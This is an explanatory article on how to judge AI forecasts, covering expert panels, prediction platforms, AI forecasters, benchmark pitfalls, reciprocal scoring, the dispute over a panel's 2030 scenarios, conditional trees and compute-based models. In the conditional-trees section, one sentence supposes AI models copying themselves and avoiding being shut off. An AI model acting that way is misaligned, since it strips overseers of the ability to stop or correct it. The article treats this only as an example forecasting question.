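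On the first reading, the result favours the more optimistic experts. A quarter of the panel had given the event at least a 20% chance of happening by 2027, and another quarter 3% or less, a ratio of nearly seven to one. But one event settles the forecasts for all three dates, so they count as only one test. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, outcomes given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

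### Platforms and AI forecasters

Forecasting platforms asked about the same event. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities, while Manifold's come from trading.

| Forecasters | Date | What AI had to do | Chance by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 14 people | January 2025 | Solve a problem independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal | 39% |
| Manifold | July 2025 | Produce a formally accepted proof | 55% |
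| Panel experts | August to September 2025 | Solve a problem or substantially assist | 20% |

The figures come from a Metaculus (2024) question, Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and the panel. The panel's question had the easiest condition to meet, unless it required the prize, yet the panel gave the lowest probability. The platforms did better here, but a single event with few participants is too little evidence to conclude that they are better at forecasting AI in general.

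Many platform questions also record less than they could because they ask only whether a result will pass a threshold. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved no, as it would have whether the best score was 41% or 84%. A question that asks for the score itself can show whether a forecaster was slightly or badly wrong.

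AI systems now make forecasts too. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best had lower (better) Brier scores than the crowd but did worse than a group of experts. Tests on questions with known answers need care because a model may have seen the answer in its training data or found it in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's results, therefore gives more weight to live contests. A team of professional forecasters won all four quarterly contests it covers, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 9 to 20 points per question.

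That lead has since disappeared. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test, ForecastBench. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems.

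Good Judgment, a company that recruits superforecasters and so has an interest in the result, objected to earlier claims that AI had matched them. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed to prediction-market questions, on which superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 and the best AI system 0.059. By July, one system ranked above the superforecasters on those questions as well.

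ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests cover many topics, so their results don't show how well a system forecasts AI in particular. ForecastBench generates about half its questions from data on subjects such as armed conflict, economics and share prices. A system could do very well on these contests and still misjudge AI progress, as the superforecasters did in 2022. AI systems could answer the same questions as the panel every month at little cost, which would produce a direct comparison within a year or two.

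### What short-dated questions leave out

Questions that resolve quickly against a published number tend to cover things that are easy to measure, and developers can improve AI fastest on tasks with a clear score. *Hurtling through 2026* acknowledges that its author chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A survey of such questions could show rapid progress and reward the people who predicted it, even if harder-to-measure work changed slowly.

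In robotics, results on a benchmark and in real homes can differ widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, which tests a simulated robot arm, but only 12% on real household tasks. An accurate forecast of the RLBench score would have helped little in predicting when robots will do household tasks such as folding laundry.

Benchmarks also change or become less useful for comparing models during the forecast period. OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents had predicted the score on a partly different test. The AI Index gives the resulting score as 66.3%, while the AI Digest survey eventually used 72.6%. The RE-Bench result came from only five of its seven problems, and better models that nobody tested might have scored higher. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run could solve only 87%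 of the SWE-bench Verified problems between them, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

Numbers from outside the labs also have faults. The panel forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, after seeing a current estimate of 2%. The economists behind that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Murphy and colleagues also dropped a question about AI in schools because many people had misread it.

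Even a sound benchmark may not change people's broader forecasts. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how they would react if AI beat people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day. Both groups said they would learn little, since many already expected AI to master the test by 2027. They would react more if AI outperformed researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. In that case, their median estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress was about 20%. But a single human attempt at such a project takes a month, and judges would have to agree on whose research was better.

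## Judging forecasts that cannot be checked in time

A panel that answers short-term questions every month will have a long record by 2030, but nobody will be able to score its forecasts for 2050 or 2100 until those years. Anyone who needs to use those forecasts before then can check them for contradictions, compare them with other skilled forecasters' answers, link them to earlier events, or replace them with a model whose inputs can be inspected, though none of these methods measures accuracy.

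### Looking for contradictions

Probabilities have to obey certain rules, and a forecaster who breaks them must be wrong somewhere. The chance that something happens by 2040 can't be lower than the chance that it happens by 2030. If one event guarantees another, the second must be at least as likely as the first. Checking these rules doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it works as well for forecasts about 2100 as for forecasts about next year.

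Checking forecasts for logical consistency does catch mistakes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) excluded 72 of the 1,479 people in an online forecasting experiment because they gave logically impossible answers to at least two of ten questions. The 69-year gap between the 2023 ESPAI dates for HLMI and full automation is a larger contradiction.

But a forecaster can pass the check and still be badly wrong. Suppose two people estimate the chance that a robot will be able to wire a house within 2, 5 and 10 years, and a robot can do it after one year.

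| Forecaster | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 5% | 10% | 15% | 0.81 |
| Incoherent | 80% | 90% | 85% | 0.02 |

The coherent forecaster did terribly, while the other did very well despite an obvious error. That forecaster gave a 90% chance for the shorter period and 85% for the longer one, but the chance can't fall as the period gets longer.

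Correcting the incoherent forecaster's error by giving 87.5% for both of the longer periods would still have improved the Brier score slightly, whatever happened. In general, for any contradictory set of probabilities, some consistent set scores better under every possible outcome. Here the score improves only from 0.0242 to 0.0238. Almost all of the difference between the two forecasters' scores comes from what they knew about robots, which a coherence check can't measure.

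### Scoring forecasters against each other

Intersubjective scoring rewards people for predicting other people's judgments instead of the event itself. For questions that nobody can settle in time, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using it alongside ordinary accuracy scores. The paper focuses on a version called reciprocal scoring.

The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone forecasts the same quantity, and the organiser pays each forecaster according to how close they came to the other team's median.

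Suppose two teams are asked what share of today's occupations machines will be able to do in 2060. The five members of Team A answer 20%, 30%, 40%, 55% and 80%, and Team B's median is 45%. Each person starts with $100 and loses five cents times the square of the difference, in percentage points, between their answer and the other team's median.

| Team A forecast | Distance from Team B's median | Payment | Error if the true share is 80% |
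|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 points | $68.75 | 60 points |
| 30% | 15 points | $88.75 | 50 points |
| 40% | 5 points | $98.75 | 40 points |
| 55% | 10 points | $95.00 | 25 points |
| 80% | 35 points | $38.75 | 0 points |

The organiser can pay everyone immediately rather than in 2060. A member of Team A earns the most by correctly predicting Team B's median forecast. If Team B's members are known to be careful and honest, the best way to predict their median is usually to estimate the truth as well as possible, so everyone has a reason to research the question properly.

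Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the only stable result. They imagine three people who are paid only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. They solve this by including at least one person whom the others know to be diligent. If everyone also expects careful work to lead to the same answer, 500 million is the only stable estimate.

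Private knowledge is another problem, because someone who has read a relevant article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

The best evidence for the method comes from the online experiment in June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast Covid cases, the weather, share prices and similar quantities for 30 June. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win money, a second that prizes would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be drawn at random. The median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. On another measure, which used people's full ranges instead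 of their central estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first (−0.51 against −0.61).

So people tried about as hard when promised a reciprocal score as when promised an ordinary one. But these questions were about events less than four weeks away, and the superforecasters' answers were close to the truth, so predicting the panel's answers was nearly the same as predicting the outcome. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the panel is wrong, which is the main worry about a forecast for 2060.

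In the example above, if the true share turns out to be 80%, the one person who got it right was paid the least. Karger and colleagues support their method with a mathematical model in which each forecaster's information differs from the truth by a random amount that averages zero. These errors mostly cancel out in a median. If everyone's information is instead too low by 35 points, both medians drop by 35 points, but the distances between forecasts and the payments stay the same, so the score cannot detect an error that both teams share.

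In their second study, two teams of forecasters largely agreed with each other but predicted too few deaths. In August 2020, the teams, each with about a dozen proven forecasters, spent two weeks predicting US deaths from Covid with and without various policies. They had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September.

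The 2020 figure was within the range the forecasters thought plausible, and the teams' ranking of the policies could be right even though their totals were too low. But the teams' agreement is weak evidence for the ranking. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander notes that forecasters could reach the standard answer on such policies by finding the best-known paper and repeating its results. Two teams that did this would agree even if the paper was wrong.

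Forecasters are especially likely to make the same errors about AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both thought AI very unlikely to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did. If the organisers had scored each group against the other group's forecasts, a superforecaster who said 5% would have done well and one who said 50% would have done very badly, even though 50% was the more accurate forecast.

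One way to reduce the problem is to ask what people will think later, when they know more. Alexander describes a chain of prediction markets about whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Traders in 2095 would predict the answer, traders in 2090 would predict the 2095 market's price, and so on back to the present. Each group would be paid within five years. Unlike reciprocal scoring, the chain ends in a real outcome, so a shared error should eventually cost somebody money. People trading today would still have to trust that later traders will notice the error.

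### The dispute over the panel's 2030 scenarios

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also relies on later opinion to settle one of its first questions. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and reduces years of research to days or weeks. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

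The panel's report first presented the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that nobody had asked the panelists for a probability. For example, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote could easily have a 90% chance of winning. The blogger titotal took the argument to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had changed the wording by 2 December 2025. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

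The two quantities differ because the predicted share also depends on how the expert expects panelists to answer. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% will choose it even if it isn't. The average share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The expert should give this answer because the institute scores answers by squared error, which rewards predicting the average. If it used absolute error instead, the best answer for an expert with the same beliefs would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

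We can work the same sum backwards from the published figure of 23%. Any of the beliefs in the table would lead an expert to that answer, so we can infer little from the figure about what the expert believes.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expert's own probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
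| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Experts would usually have to give different numbers for the two quantities unless they expected the panel to be unanimous and correct.

The panelists may not have answered the question they were asked. The question, including its scenarios, was three and a half pages long, and titotal reports that one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it. The 23% therefore probably mixes predicted shares with personal probabilities in unknown proportions, and rewording the report cannot separate them.

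The institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Nobody could then score a direct probability, but a vote of the panel gives a definite result. Ezra Karger adds that the method can get useful information even from a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because that person can still make a good forecast of what everyone else will say. Karger also argues that the error has little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which has other support.

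That last point is fair, since this was one of 18 questions. But it was also one of the few about AI progress as a whole, so readers were especially likely to quote it. A single question also mixes a panelist's view of AI with their view of the panel. As titotal points out, a panelist could answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel completely, or because they think the panel will choose at random. titotal suggests asking first for the probability of rapid progress, then for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share who will choose it if progress really is rapid. Nobody can score the first answer objectively, but the other two can be used to reward effort and to see how far the panelist trusts the panel.

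Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that panelists couldn't choose anything slower. Starting the scale so high may have pulled their answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, an author of the report, replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Only a second version of the question with a lower starting point could show whether the scale influenced the answers.

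### Linking distant forecasts to early events

Forecasters can also state in advance how an early event would change their long-term forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 20% chance that a certain early event will happen. If the event happens, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%.

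These numbers imply that the event is about five times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe (25%) as in one that doesn't (5%). Bayes' rule gives the update:

1. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3.
2. The event is one-fifth as likely if catastrophe is coming, so seeing it multiplies the odds by 1/5, which makes them 1 to 15.
3. Odds of 1 to 15 are a probability of 1/16, or about 6.2%.

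If the event doesn't happen, the multiplier is 95/75, or about 1.27, and the odds rise to 0.42 to 1, which is 29.7%.

The institute also gives the numbers for an imagined sceptic, whose starting estimate is 1%. This would rise to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and fall to 0.41% if it did not. Although one person starts at 25% and the other at 1%, both are coherent, because each person's possible later estimates, weighted by their probability, average out to the starting estimate.

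To find the most useful early question, researchers need to compare such updates. *Conditional Trees* sets out the calculation. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure the change from an old probability *p* to a new one *q* as:

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the forecast doesn't change and grows with the size of the update. A question's value is the average of *D* over its possible answers, weighted by the probability the forecaster gives each one. Dividing that value by its maximum, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the question is expected to remove.

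For the worried person, *D* is 0.123 if the event happens and 0.0057 if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or 0.029. The maximum is 0.562, so the question removes about 5% of the uncertainty, compared with about 9% for the sceptic's question.

A question about a dramatic event can have little value if the forecaster considers the event very unlikely. In the institute's study of 22 people, a finding that AI models could copy themselves and avoid being shut off would have raised the sceptics' estimate tenfold. But they thought this finding so unlikely that, by this formula, the question removes less than 2% of their uncertainty.

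That study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk.

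No early question they found was expected to close much of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which milestone surveys mostly ask about, did not seem to be strong sources of disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and how soon. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Perfectly accurate forecasts about coding or laundry would therefore do little to settle this dispute, though they might do more to settle one about the date of HLMI.

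Questions that resolve early and are informative about later outcomes are hard to find without a deliberate search. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI or existential risk, and turned their ideas into 75 questions. Eight forecasters with strong records then rated a selection of these, along with ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative of these was whether AI systems would deprive large numbers of people of basic rights or assets, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. It removed 3.6% of the raters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the most informative popular question, regardless of due date.

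Those figures are rough because they come from eight raters who spent no more than a minute on each forecast. A deeper limitation is that the method measures how a person thinks two events are related, and the person may be wrong. If the worried person in the example is mistaken about the five-to-one ratio, the early event will move their estimate by the wrong amount, and nobody will find out before 2100. Researchers can at least check in 2030 whether early events happened as often as people expected, and whether people changed their minds as they said they would.

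The ESPAI could easily use this method by asking some respondents for their HLMI date assuming that a robot passes the laundry test by 2030, and others for their date assuming that none does. If the two dates were nearly the same, the laundry result would have little bearing on respondents' HLMI forecast. If they were far apart, readers could use the early result to move the forecast in the direction respondents thought it should go.

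### Explicit models

A model replaces a forecaster's overall impression with stated inputs and a rule for combining them. Suppose machines will match people once somebody trains a system using *R* operations. The largest training run so far used 10²⁶ operations, and the largest run grows fourfold every year. The wait is then log(*R*/10²⁶)/log 4 years.

| Operations required | Wait with fourfold growth | Wait with twofold growth |
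|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10³⁵ | 15 years | 30 years |
| 10⁴¹ | 25 years | 50 years |

Someone who disagrees with the calculated date can say which input they would change, which is much harder with a survey answer of "2047". Each year, anyone with good data can also check two of the inputs, the size of the largest training run and how fast it is growing. But the amount of computing required to reach human level affects the date as much as any other input, and nobody can observe it until machines reach that level.

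Real models have the same difficulty. Some estimate the requirement from the computing capacity of the human brain, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude. The review adds that a single person or team usually builds each influential model. Being able to check a model is much less useful if nobody does so, and the review says that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or vary the assumptions.

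Published forecasts give very different dates. Grace and colleagues list median years of 2052 for a model based on comparisons with biology, 2064 for one based on simulating a whole brain, after 2100 for two others, and after 3000 for one based on the rate of new research insights. The human-judgment forecasts they list for comparison, excluding their own surveys, range only from 2031 to 2060. Some of the spread arises because some forecasts concern artificial general intelligence and others concern AI that transforms the economy, but explicit reasoning has still not produced agreement. Forecasters who read one another's work tend to give similar dates, so the narrower range of the human forecasts doesn't prove that they are better.

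Researchers can backtest a model by giving it only the data available in, say, 2016, and comparing its predictions with what happened next. This can quickly reveal a bad model, but a good result is weak evidence when the history is short.

Modern AI based on deep learning dates from about 2012, which gives 14 years of data. If a model needs at least four years of data before its first forecast, a researcher can test five-year forecasts beginning in each year from 2016 to 2021. This gives six tests, but only two of them, 2016 to 2021 and 2021 to 2026, cover periods that don't overlap each other. No twenty-year forecasts can be tested yet.

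The people who build models also know how the history turned out. If they try 20 useless models, each with an independent 10% chance of fitting the past by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will fit. That model would look impressive if they published it alone. Even without such selection, a model may fit because people worked to make the trend continue. Gordon Moore called his law about computer chips more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies used it as a target. A model that extends such a trend will do well in backtests for as long as the industry keeps aiming for it.

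The most serious problem is that the past contains no example of machines matching people. All three requirements in the table imply that this should not have happened yet, so a backtest gives them all the same score, although their dates are up to 20 years apart with fourfold growth and up to 40 years apart with twofold growth. The data rule out only requirements that somebody has already met.

Parts of a model can still be tested before the date it forecasts for human-level AI. If its builders publish yearly predictions for computing, spending and benchmark scores along with that date, others can score those predictions as they fall due. Repeated errors in these inputs would undermine the forecast date too. Accurate predictions would support the model's growth rates, but would not reduce the uncertainty in its estimate of what human-level AI requires.
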